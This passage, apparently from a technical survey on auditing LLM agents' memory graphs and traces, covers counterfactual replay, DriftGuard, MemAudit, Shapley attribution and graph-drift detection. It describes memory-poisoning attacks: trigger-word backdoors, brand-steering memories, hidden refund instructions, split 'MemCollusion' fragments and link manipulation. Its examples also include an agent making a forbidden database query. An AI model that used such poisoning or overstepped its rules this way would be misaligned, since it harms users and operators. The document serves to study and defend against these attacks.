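If the analyst assumes that each step depends on all earlier steps, the first step of a run has the same advantage, because it has the most steps depending on it.

Retrieval can widen the gap, as it does with HeLa-Mem's joint-retrieval edges. The memory system *MEMOIR* (2026) has a related problem. It credits a memory when that memory's words appear in the agent's answer, so memories it has already retrieved get more chances to earn credit. To counter this, it gives a bonus to rarely tried memories. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a stored score acts like a reward once it affects which memories an agent reuses, even though the model itself never changes.

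Some systems use centrality to decide which memories to keep. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) score each node in a memory graph by how recently the system accessed it (weight 0.35), how often it did so (0.25), the node's degree (0.20) and its age (0.20). A search starts from up to five matching nodes and collects neighbours up to two edges away. The search counts as an access for every node it visits, so the system may keep a node because it is next to a frequently accessed one.

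In their test, pruning removed 9.8% of 27,021 nodes but only 5.5% of the edges, which raised the average degree of the remaining nodes from 3.44 to 3.61. An analyst comparing the graph before and after might conclude that the agent's memory had become more tightly connected. Pruning left the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones almost unchanged, at 0.293 compared with 0.292, although the share that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. The experiment did not test degree separately, so it doesn't show whether including degree in the score helped.

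Scoring memories by their outcomes can keep this feedback from escalating. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated a system that retrieves memories more often if they have led to successes and lowers their scores when they lead to failures. After 10,000 episodes, the scores were about as accurate as when the system chose memories uniformly at random, even without a bonus for rarely retrieved memories. A popular memory that caused failures was retrieved less often. However, the simulated environment never changed, while an agent's tasks do. A joint-retrieval edge also lacks this correction if it records only that two memories were retrieved together, and not whether they led to success or failure.

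The embedding model can also create hubs through the hubness effect in nearest-neighbour graphs. Fei and colleagues show that added links can change which memories a PageRank-based system selects, so a memory may rank highly because someone deliberately added links.

### Does a high rank predict the effect of removal?

A centrality ranking is useful if it predicts what changes when the analyst removes a memory, and does so better than a simple count of how often the agent used that memory. The count is the right comparison because it comes straight from the log, without the need to build a graph.

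There is good reason to doubt that centrality would pass. *Betweenness Centrality is not a Network Resilience Metric* (Bhagat-Conway, 2026) gives the example of a mainland and an island joined by a single bridge with a betweenness of 1,280. Adding a second, longer bridge makes the first much less critical, but the first bridge's betweenness stays at 1,280 because every shortest path between the two still uses it.

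Duplicate notes cause the same problem for degree. A note in a cluster of ten copies has at least nine edges, yet removing it probably changes nothing because the other nine remain. The only note with the rule against calling the production database directly might have just one or two edges, but removing it could cause serious damage. Ranking by usage counts can also place such a note low if the agent rarely needs it.

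Simple measures of past use can be hard to beat. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, studied 64 transitions between turns in eight coding sessions. They ranked parts of the history by attention, the weight the model gave each part when producing its previous turn, and kept the top 10% of the text. This text contained a median of about 0.68 of the file names, function names and other identifiers in the next turn, weighted towards rarer ones. A selector given the next turn's identifiers in advance reached 0.71, so a graph measure has very little room to improve on past use. But the study measured whether the agent would return to the same material, and an agent can return to a note that doesn't affect its decisions.

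Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on agents' memories in *MemRefine*. They shrank graphs of linked notes from long conversations, then asked questions about what had been said. One method used PageRank to prioritise which near-duplicate notes to keep, favouring those with higher scores. If the store was still too large, it merged low-scoring notes with their neighbours. In Kim and colleagues' own method, a language model read pairs of similar notes and decided whether to delete one, merge them or keep both.

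The PageRank method was competitive when most of the store remained, but its results fell much faster than the language model's as the cuts got deeper. When the language model decided what to cut, the overlap between the answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.401 to 0.363 as the store shrank to 30% of its original size. Kim and colleagues attribute the PageRank method's decline to centrality not showing whether a note holds a fact that a later question will need. A rule that used similarity without PageRank also declined sharply, so the problem may be fixed rules in general and not only centrality.

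No published study seems to have checked whether centrality predicts the effect of removing an agent's memories better than counts of use do. Kim and colleagues did not compare PageRank with counts of use. They removed many notes at once and measured recall of conversations, not how an agent acts. Tan and colleagues compared their audit with deleting the most retrieved memories, but their graph score measures contradiction between neighbours, not centrality in general.

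The check could cover only part of the store. An analyst could find pairs of notes that the agent has retrieved equally often, with one much more central than the other, then remove each note in turn and rerun the same tasks. If removing the more central notes doesn't change the agent's behaviour more than removing the less central ones does, the analyst can rank notes by retrieval count without using the graph.

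## Removing memories or steps and rerunning the agent

Deleting a note from a memory graph shows how that note connects the others, but not whether the agent needs it. In the graph of six notes, deleting C, the login note that mentions the cache, cuts the other login notes off from the billing notes. A program can work this out instantly, but the calculation uses only the edges, not what C says. To find out whether the assistant needs C, an analyst has to remove it from the assistant's memory, rerun the same task and observe what the assistant does.

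Recalculating the graph without a node is more like rerunning the agent without a memory when the memory system searches by following the graph's edges. Deleting a node from HippoRAG2's graph, for example, can change which passages the agent reads. But recalculating the graph still shows only what the model would receive, not how it would respond.

### Predicting a perturbation from the wiring

Experiments on cells are slow, so biologists have tried to predict the results from network maps. In *Predicting perturbation patterns from the topology of biological networks*, Santolini and Barabási (2018) took biochemical networks with measured reaction rates and tested how well the wiring alone predicted the spread of a perturbation. The predictions were 65% to 80% accurate. They also compared a network model with experiments that removed or overproduced components of the pathway bacteria use to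 steer towards or away from chemicals. The model correctly predicted the direction of about 80% of the resulting changes.

These results are encouraging, but *Towards perturbation prediction of biological networks using deep learning*, a later study of the same 87 networks, found that wiring alone was not enough for accurate prediction. Combining the wiring with a neural network reached 73%. The wiring in these networks also contains more causal information than most memory graphs do. Its edges come from equations that describe how a change in one molecule alters the production or loss of another, whereas an edge in a memory graph may only mean that two notes are similar.

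Predictions are harder when the edges are less certain and the outcome is the activity of thousands of genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large single-cell datasets. One test used data from human cells in which experimenters had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. All seven had substantially larger errors than a baseline that added the individual effects of the two genes.

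None of the models consistently beat a prediction of the average response for single genes they had not seen perturbed. Only a simple linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell consistently did better. *Systema* likewise found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods across ten data sets. The question is still open, because the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that deep models do better on some newer measures. For agents, the linear model's result suggests that a modest number of real reruns, even on a different agent, could be more useful than a large archive of ordinary traces.

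A rerun can still mislead an analyst about what a memory or step does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a chip from early home computers, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still run each of three video games. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of a similar number had no effect. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Similarly, if an assistant stops making payments when it loses a certain note, the note might contain a preference for making payments or only the date format that the payment form requires.

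### Counterfactual replay, step by step

Counterfactual replay restarts an agent from a recorded state with one memory or step changed, and compares what follows. Suppose the debugging assistant queries the production database directly while repairing a login test, although its instructions forbid this. It had just retrieved five notes, and one of them describes a direct query as the quickest way to look up a user. To test whether this note was responsible, the analyst does the following:

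1. Restore everything as it was just before the query, including the conversation, the files and a copy of the database.
2. Let the assistant continue with all five notes unchanged.
3. Restore the same state again, change the suspect note and let the assistant continue.
4. Compare the next action in the two branches, and then the final outcomes.
5. Repeat both branches several times.

Step 2 is necessary because a language model can choose differently on a second attempt. If the analyst compared the changed branch only with the original recording, some of the difference could be chance. Say the assistant queries the database in four of five reruns with the note intact and in one of five with the note changed. The estimated effect of the note is

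4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6

If the note had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. With 16 of 20 and 4 of 20, the estimated effect would be the same, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times.

An analyst can change the note in several ways. Deleting it is simplest, but this also shortens the text the model reads, and if the search runs again, a sixth note may take its place. Pan and colleagues have a language model rewrite the memory, removing any harmful instruction and keeping the rest. The analyst can also replace the note with a harmless one of the same length. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes keeping the text but changing its apparent source. In one experiment the paper cites, models were much more likely to correct a false claim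 when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning.

The same procedure works for steps. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces one action in a failed run and lets the agent continue five times. As a control, it also replays the original action and lets the agent continue five times. A diagnosis's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so it doesn't count successes the agent would have had anyway.

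Replacing a step with a better one tests whether the run can be repaired, but it doesn't necessarily identify the cause of the failure, because a replacement that supplies the right answer could rescue a run at many different points. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) count a step as responsible if any of three proposed corrections turns failure into success. On three of their four benchmarks, they could not rerun the remaining steps, so they used a model to predict the outcome. These three benchmarks account for 354 of the 555 reported repairs.

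Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids supplying an answer. The method keeps all the steps before a chosen one, has the same model make that decision again and runs forward many times. Consider a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the model would choose the refund 60% of the time in this situation, the results would be:

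| Step the model repeats | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% |
| Decide to refund | 60% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision because rerunning it also reruns every later step. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step where a rerun still changes the outcome, which here is the decision to refund. The paper tests the rule only on artificial examples with a known cause, so it is unclear how well the rule works when a real agent gradually commits itself over dozens of steps.

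### DriftGuard: learning from replays

Replaying every retrieved memory takes too long for an agent that someone is waiting for. In their DriftGuard system, Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and train a small model to predict the results. At each action, they restore the saved state and run one branch with a memory as it was and another with the rewritten version. They repeat each pair three times and use a majority vote to assign four labels:

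| Label | What has to happen when the memory is rewritten |
|---|---|
| Action change | The next action uses a different tool, different arguments or a different order of calls |
| Attack removal | An attack that had succeeded now fails |
| Violation removal | The agent no longer breaks a rule that it had broken |
| Task recovery | A task that had failed now succeeds |

A memory counts as causing drift if it has any of the four labels. The last three labels require an improvement, but the action-change label applies even if the new action is no better. Since the rewriting is supposed to remove only harmful content, a changed action probably means the memory contained something harmful. The labels depend on how well the language model rewrites the memory, and Pan and colleagues discard pairs in which the model left the suspected instruction in place or damaged useful content.

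They tested the trained predictor on three collections of attacks. MINJA involves an agent that handles clinical records, AgentPoison one that plans driving, and MPBench a mixture of agents and six classes of attack. For comparison, they asked three large language models to rank the same memories, with and without a few worked examples. Claude Opus 5 with examples was usually the best of these judges. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent under attack, the results were:

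| Collection | Memories that cause drift | AUROC, Claude Opus 5 | AUROC, DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of harmless memories. In MPBench, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories cause drift. DriftGuard would catch about 23 of them and also flag 96 harmless ones. Across the study's three agents, 2.7% to 10.6% of memories caused drift, but these runs were under deliberate attack. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use. If it were one in 1,000 and DriftGuard performed as well as it did on MPBench, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

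DriftGuard outperformed the judges even though its predictor is a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, which is good evidence that replay data is useful. The result is weaker evidence that judges cannot do the task, because the predictor was trained on runs from the same collections, while the judges saw at most a few examples, and stronger models have come out since.

When Pan and colleagues removed the record of the run so far from the predictor's input, its AUROC on MINJA fell from 0.94 to 0.87, and when they shuffled the record instead, it fell to 0.71. Whether a memory does harm therefore depends on what the agent is doing when it retrieves it. A centrality score can't reflect this because it is calculated once for the whole store and gives the memory the same value in every situation.

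### MemAudit: combining replay with a graph

Tan and colleagues' audit, MemAudit, turns its replays and its graph of similar memories into two scores. For a memory m that the agent retrieved before a harmful event, the influence score is

influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output after removing m)

where h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The score is 1 if removing m prevents the harm and 0 if the harm still happens, and the method adds up the scores over all the harmful events. The anomaly score is

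anomaly(m) = Σ w(m, n) · sim(m, n)

The sum runs over m's neighbours n in the graph, where w measures how strongly the texts of m and n contradict each other and sim is their similarity. The method puts both scores on a common scale, ranks memories by 0.6 times the influence score plus 0.4 times the anomaly score, and deletes those at the top.

Tan and colleagues tested this on two attacks. In one, planted memories taught an agent to change the letter of its answer to any multiple-choice question that contained the word "food". In the other, they led a shopping agent to buy a particular brand's product when a customer asked for a toothbrush. The planted memories made up 20% of the store in the question task and 15% in the shopping task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded this often after each kind of deletion:

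| Memories deleted | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Most often retrieved | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Most contradictory to nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence score | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Highest anomaly score | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the most retrieved memories did little, presumably because the agent also retrieved many harmless memories often. This suggests that retrieval counts alone are not a reliable way to find the source of a problem. The anomaly score did about as well as replay on the shopping task without rerunning the agent, and adding it to the influence score eliminated both attacks. This is the most direct evidence so far that a graph measure can improve on perturbation alone.

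The combined result is sensitive to the weight on the influence score, however. When Tan and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.6 to 0.4, the attack on questions succeeded 34% of the time after deletion, and when they raised it to 0.8, the attack succeeded 29% of the time. The shopping results also dipped sharply at 0.6. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the weight, so the perfect scores may partly reflect a setting that happened to suit these attacks. It also gives two figures, 10% and 0%, for what appears to be the same test with DeepSeek.

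The method broke down when planted memories were common. When they made up 25% of the store, the attack on questions still succeeded 60% of the time after the audit. In the shopping task, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time when they made up 24%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the planted memories supporting one another. Removing one leaves others that have the same effect, so its influence score is low. Their anomaly scores also fall because they agree with each other.

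Slow drift could easily produce the same situation without an attacker. If an assistant adopts a bad workaround in March and writes a note about it after every session, by June the store will contain dozens of notes recommending it. None would look out of place, and removing any one of them would not change what the assistant does when it is rerun.

### Duplicate notes and split instructions

Gene knockout experiments have the same problem. Some pairs of genes can do the same job, so a cell survives the loss of either one but dies without both. Biologists find such pairs by knocking out two genes at once, but yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form almost 18 million pairs to test.

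Testing single genes does not reveal which pairs will interact. Among 124,000 possible combinations, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 in which switching on two genes together changed the activity of a third by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. None of the deep-learning models they tested predicted these interactions better than a baseline that assumed the pair would have no effect.

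For memories, the reverse problem also exists. One note might contain an attacker's account number and another an instruction to send refunds to the account on file. Pan and colleagues cite an attack, MemCollusion, that assembles harmless-looking fragments in this way. Let v be 1 if the agent does something harmful and 0 if it does not:

| | Neither note | One note | Both notes | Effect of removing A from both | Effect of adding A to neither |
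|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B give the same bad instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B each hold half of it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing one note at a time misses duplicates, because the remaining copy still affects the agent. Adding one note at a time to an empty context misses an instruction split across two notes, because neither part works alone. An analyst who runs only one of these tests can wrongly rule out both notes as causes.

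Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, respond by measuring a memory's credit relative to the other memories present:

credit of m, given S = V(S with m added) − V(S)

V is the agent's expected reward, and S is a set of other memories. If two notes contain the same useful fact, each has high credit when S is empty and zero credit when S contains the other. Guo and colleagues sample sets that range from empty to nearly as large as the agent's memory budget allows, and train a predictor on the results. They then use the predictor to select memories one at a time, recalculating the credits after each choice, so a memory loses its value once its duplicate has been selected. They acknowledge that this procedure can miss memories that are useful only together.

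On simulated household tasks, an agent with a 500-token memory budget succeeded 86.6% of the time when it chose memories this way, compared with 65.7% when it chose them by matching words. The predictions identified useful memories only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.74. Relevance to the current situation had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

Guo and colleagues also report that 86.9% of 1,041 interventions produced no measurable change. Average credit was 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 at other times, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that a memory's effect depends on the situation. Guo and colleagues describe these statistics as the results of removing one memory from the full set of candidates. This test can miss a useful memory when a duplicate remains, so the 86.9% figure does not show that nearly nine in ten memories are useless.

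Shapley values offer a more even-handed division of responsibility. The idea comes from game theory. An analyst imagines adding the memories in every possible order, records how much the outcome changes when each one arrives, and averages the changes. With two notes there are two orders, so

Shapley value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

For the duplicates this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and for the split instruction it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In both cases, each note gets half the responsibility.

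Shah applies the same calculation to steps. In an artificial run that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, the exact value for each step is 0.455, and the method's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Testing one step at a time would give 0.91 and 0.70. These sum to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91, because rerunning the earlier step also reruns the later one.

Shapley values can make a widespread problem look minor. If ten notes give the same bad instruction, each gets a value of only 0.1, and a detector that looks for high individual values may miss all ten. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since five memories can form 32 sets and ten can form 1,024. According to Guo and colleagues, another system, MeClear, first screens memories by removing them one at a time and then estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets. If the screening discards every memory that has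 no effect when removed alone, it will discard the duplicates before their Shapley values are estimated.

It may be better to remove a whole idea at once, as Cloos and colleagues did with their agent's belief about throwing rocks. In a large memory store, module detection could help find the notes that belong to the same idea.

### Whether the replay matches the original run

These comparisons all assume that the restored agent starts from the same position as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce, tested this assumption in an environment where tool calls fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment or from how they restored it. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared what followed with how the live run continued. The restored snapshots were identical to the originals byte for byte.

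Even so, the continuations diverged in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. Random numbers determined which calls failed. A program draws these numbers in order from a sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed. The live run had used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record the run's position in it. The restored run therefore started the sequence again, and different calls failed. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched.

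Comparing copies restored from the same snapshot would not have caught the error. Five such copies agreed in all 24 cases because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. Checking the final grade would not have caught it either, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked and always ended with the same result. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying another approach, and the study did not test how often that would change the outcome.

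Restoring an earlier state can miss other parts of it too. In a second environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect until the researchers also reset the versions in the computer's memory, and the software gave no error message. Canale and Soulis guard against such problems by re-executing every recorded action up to the chosen step and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte.

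The language model can be the hardest part to reproduce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three identical requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the earlier ones. On a system they controlled, all 34 replies were identical. This is a small sample, but providers often process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the calculations. Most analysts of commercial agents will therefore have to compare how often something happens across many reruns. This can show that a note makes a forbidden query more likely, but not that a particular query would not have happened without the note.

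If the analyst controls the seed, both branches in a pair should use the same one, which makes them easier to compare. Each repeat should use a different seed, because five repeats that all use the same random numbers may amount to one observation.

Even with a perfect snapshot, an analyst who removes a memory may miss effects it had before the snapshot was taken. Suppose the assistant retrieved a bad note in March, changed a settings file because of it and wrote three more notes that repeat the advice. If the analyst restores the state from June and removes only the original note, the changed settings file and the other three notes remain. The test then measures only what the original note still contributes in June, which could be nothing even if that note started the whole problem. To measure its full effect, the analyst has to restore the state from before the assistant first used the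 note and rerun everything since, which will rarely be practical for an agent that has worked for months.

Few studies deal with these difficulties. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued running the same agent from there, and the other found three. They recommend that researchers who explain behaviour by replay report how often an unedited replay matches the live run.

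### How many reruns it takes

Only memories the agent retrieved can directly influence a decision, so testing the entire store is usually unnecessary. If the agent retrieved five memories before a harmful event, removing each one in turn and running each version three times, plus three reruns with all five memories, takes 18 reruns. Testing every combination of the five memories three times would take 96. For 20 such events, the totals are 360 and 1,920 reruns, each of which may involve dozens of tool calls.

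A few repeats can be enough if the analyst only wants training data, because errors in individual labels partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of labels. Pan and colleagues found that DriftGuard's AUROC on AgentPoison rose from 0.924 with one replay per memory to 0.941 with three, and did not improve with five. An operator who has to decide whether a single note caused a single action cannot rely on this averaging, and the earlier example of 4 in 5 against 1 in 5 shows that three or five repeats provide little evidence.

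Once trained, DriftGuard adds about 1.5 seconds to a task, and direct replay takes roughly 20 times as long. This time saving depends on the agent still behaving as it did when DriftGuard was trained. If the model changes or the agent takes on a new kind of task, someone would have to run new replays to check the predictions. Pan and colleagues do not guarantee that their fixes remain safe in unfamiliar settings.

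When an agent drifts slowly, there may be no harmful event for the analyst to start from. The analyst can instead choose a set of routine tasks, remove one module of notes at a time and rerun the tasks in a test environment. With 15 modules, 20 tasks and five repeats, this takes 1,500 reruns, plus 100 with the full store. The analyst also needs a control, because removing any group of notes may disrupt the agent a little. For a module of 20 notes, a fair control would be 20 notes from elsewhere in the store that are about as long and are retrieved about as often. If removing the module changes the agent's choices and removing the control notes does not, the module's content is probably responsible. If neither has any effect, the analyst should search the rest of the store for copies of the module's advice before ruling the module out.

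## Comparing an agent's graphs over time

When slow drift leaves no harmful event to replay, an analyst can compare the agent's graphs from week to week and look for a lasting change. The analyst must decide how much activity to include in each graph, which nodes count as the same in two graphs, how to measure the difference, and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

### Windows, nodes and alarms

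If each graph covers one week, quiet weeks give smaller graphs than busy ones. The analyst can avoid this by putting the same number of tasks or interactions into each graph. *Agent Drift*, for example, uses windows of 50 interactions. Short windows are noisy, while long ones delay detection and mix behaviour from before and after a change.

Memory graphs are harder to compare because old notes usually stay in the store. If the debugging assistant has 900 notes in May and writes 100 more in June, even a complete change in what it writes affects only a tenth of June's nodes. The similarity between two old notes also stays the same unless someone edits a note or replaces the embedding model. It is therefore better to compare only the notes written each month, or only the joint-retrieval edges formed that month.

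Matching nodes is easy if they are tools, since "run test" means the same thing in May and June. It is harder if they are exact calls with their arguments, because few such calls recur, or notes that the software merges and rewrites. Some methods need no matching. *Size agnostic change point detection framework for evolving networks* (Miller and Mokryn, 2019) looks for changes in the distribution of degrees, without tracking individual nodes. But if the assistant replaces a safe tool with a forbidden one and uses it in the same places, the degrees stay the same. *Tracking network dynamics* (2018), a survey of graph distances, recommends measures that compare individual edges when the identities of the nodes matter, as they do here.

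For the alarm, many monitoring systems use a control chart, a method from factory quality control. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a measure over a reference period, and raise an alarm when a new value falls outside

μ ± kσ

A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes. If the values followed a normal distribution, k = 3 would give a false alarm in about one window in 370. Graph distances often aren't normally distributed, so it is safer to measure the false alarm rate on periods when nothing changed.

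### Measuring the distance between two graphs

The simplest distance counts the edges that appear in one graph and not the other. It treats every edge alike, although losing the only link between two groups changes a graph more than losing one link of many inside a group. DeltaCon, which Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos (2013), in *DELTACON*, designed to reflect this difference, starts by calculating how strongly each node is connected to every other:

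S = [I + ε²D − εA]⁻¹

A is the table of edges, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 1/(1 + the highest degree). The entry s_ij is large if many short paths join i and j. A direct edge contributes roughly ε, a path of two edges roughly ε², and so on. The distance between graphs 1 and 2 is

d = √[ Σ (√s_ij,1 − √s_ij,2)² ]

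summed over all pairs of nodes, and the similarity is 1/(1 + d), which is 1 for identical graphs.

Take the six notes again, with A, B and C about the login test, D, E and F about billing, and one edge from C to D. With ε = 0.25 throughout, three small changes give these results:

| Change | Edges changed | DeltaCon similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the edge A–B | 1 | 0.69 |
| Remove the edge C–D, which joins the two topics | 1 | 0.48 |
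| Add a new login note linked to A and B | 2 | 0.44 |

DeltaCon distinguishes the first two changes, as intended. But the third change has the largest effect on the distance, and it may only mean that the assistant fixed another login bug. DeltaCon treats a node that exists in only one graph as an unconnected node in the other, so every new note with links adds to the distance. The analyst can exclude the third change by comparing only the six original notes, but this would also hide any drift that appears in new notes.

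The extra weight on connecting edges may not suit agents either. In the yeast studies, proteins that connected distant parts of the network were not especially likely to be essential, and C and D are linked only because both mention the cache.

Koutra and colleagues tested DeltaCon on daily emails at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They flagged days when the similarity to the neighbouring day was more than three standard deviations below the median, and these coincided with major events in the scandal. This is suggestive, but they looked for matching events after flagging the days and gave no false-alarm rate. There was also so much Enron news in autumn 2001 that many days were close to some event.

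### Comparing modules instead of whole graphs

An overall distance does not show which part of the graph changed, so an analyst may prefer to compare modules. One way is to run module detection on each month's graph and calculate the adjusted Rand index of the two divisions. Let a be the number of pairs of notes that share a module in the first month, b the number in the second, and c the number in both, out of N pairs:

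ARI = (c − ab/N) / [(a + b)/2 − ab/N]

The term ab/N is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Suppose the six notes form the modules {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} in May, and {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} in June. Then a = 6, b = 7, c = 4 and N = 15, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Only note C has moved, and in a large store one such move would barely change the index.

Leiden can return different modules for the same graph, so the analyst also needs to compute the index between repeated runs on an unchanged graph. If the index averages 0.94 between those runs, as it did for Hossain and Sarıyüce, an index of 0.93 between May and June is not evidence of drift.

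*Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?* (Langfelder, Luo and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that avoids the second round of module detection. The paper studies gene co-expression networks, where an edge means that two genes tend to be active in the same samples. The method takes a module from a reference network and checks whether the same genes still form a module in a test network. Some statistics measure density, or how strongly the genes are still linked. Others measure connectivity, such as whether the strongest links and the hubs inside the module are still the same.

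To find out what chance would produce, the method shuffles the module labels among the genes many times and recalculates each statistic:

Z = (observed value − mean of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values

Z_summary is the average of two scores, one that combines the density scores and one that combines the connectivity scores. Based on simulations, Langfelder and colleagues suggest that a value above 10 is strong evidence that the module is preserved, 2 to 10 is weak to moderate evidence, and below 2 is no evidence.

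Z_summary averaged 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 4 for how well it separated preserved from unpreserved modules in seven simulated scenarios. Methods that detect modules twice and compare the results averaged 2.6. In real data, module detection on women's brain tissue found no counterpart to three modules from men's, which could have been mistaken for a sex difference. The preservation statistics gave moderate to strong evidence that all three were present in the women's tissue.

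The cut-offs do not transfer easily to agents, because Z depends on the size of the module. Suppose a joint-retrieval graph has 100 notes and 300 edges, spread evenly outside the modules. A random pair is linked about 6% of the time. If 40% of the pairs within a module are linked, Z for density is about 15 when the module has 15 notes, but only 4.5 when it has five. Langfelder and colleagues offer a ranking that depends much less on size, but it only shows which modules are better preserved than others. Their "small" simulated modules had 25 to 100 nodes, and an agent's new habit might begin with fewer notes.

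Testing May's modules on June's graph shows which old patterns have faded, often because a project ended. For detecting drift, it is more useful to test June's modules on May's graph, because this shows which patterns are new. The test works for joint-retrieval edges between notes that existed in both months, and for trace graphs with tools as nodes. It cannot work for a module made entirely of new notes, because none of them are in May's graph.

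### Finding when the change happened

Measuring the distance between consecutive weekly graphs can miss a lasting change if each step is small, and it can raise an alarm over a single unusual week. Change-point detection searches for a date that divides the sequence into two periods whose graphs have different typical structure.

Peel and Clauset (2014), in *Detecting change points in the large-scale structure of evolving networks*, use a model that sorts nodes into nested groups and estimates the chance of an edge within and between groups. They apply it to a sliding window of several graphs, usually four. For each possible date t in the window, they calculate

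Λ(t) = log P(graphs before t) + log P(graphs after t) − log P(all the graphs)

The first two terms use separate link probabilities for the two periods, and the last uses one set for the whole window. The best candidate for the date of a change is the one with the largest Λ. Since two sets of probabilities nearly always fit better than one, the method simulates 1,000 windows in which nothing changes and counts how often their largest Λ is at least as high as the observed one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the method reports a change.

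Tests of this method used artificial networks of 30 nodes, where groups merged, split, formed or broke up at a known time. The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, and the method missed few changes unless they were very small. Versions that tracked only average degree, average path length or clustering had similar false-alarm rates but missed most changes, even large ones. This is partly because the networks were designed to keep the same expected number of edges throughout, so the changes had almost no effect on average degree.

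The method also did well on 35 weeks of data on which of 97 MIT students and staff were near each other. It found nearly all of the 16 known events, such as holidays and exam periods, and a few other changes. Together, average degree and clustering found only two changes.

Thirty nodes is about the size of a graph of one agent's tools, so these results are encouraging for trace graphs. They are less relevant to memory graphs, because the method requires the same nodes in every window. The 5% false alarm rate applies to each window, so an operator who checks weekly for a year should expect two or three false alarms from an agent that has not changed, though overlapping windows may bunch them together. Since the method needs graphs from after the change, an alarm can come weeks late.

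### Growth and repeated testing

A memory store usually grows even if the agent behaves exactly as before, and many measures change with its size. Density is the share of possible edges that exist. In a graph of n nodes with average degree k,

density = k / (n − 1)

Suppose each note has three edges on average while the store grows from 100 notes to 1,000:

| Measure | 100 notes | 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
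| Average degree | 3 | 3 |
| Density | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Best modularity of a random graph | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The last row uses Guimerà and colleagues' formula. An analyst who saw density fall by 90% and modularity rise by 0.1 might conclude that the assistant's memory had split into separate concerns, even though only the number of notes had changed.

The way the software draws edges determines which measure stays constant. If each note links to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, average degree hardly changes and density falls. If the software links every pair above a similarity threshold and the mix of topics stays the same, density is roughly constant and average degree rises from 3 to about 30. A fairer comparison takes equal-sized random samples of the two months' notes, builds a graph from each by the same rule, and repeats this many times.

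Trace graphs can also differ just because one week was busier than another. Suppose an assistant goes from reading to editing 10 times in one week, from editing to testing 6 times and from testing to writing a note 4 times. The next week it does twice as much work, and the counts are 20, 12 and 8. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 20, although the assistant worked in the same way.

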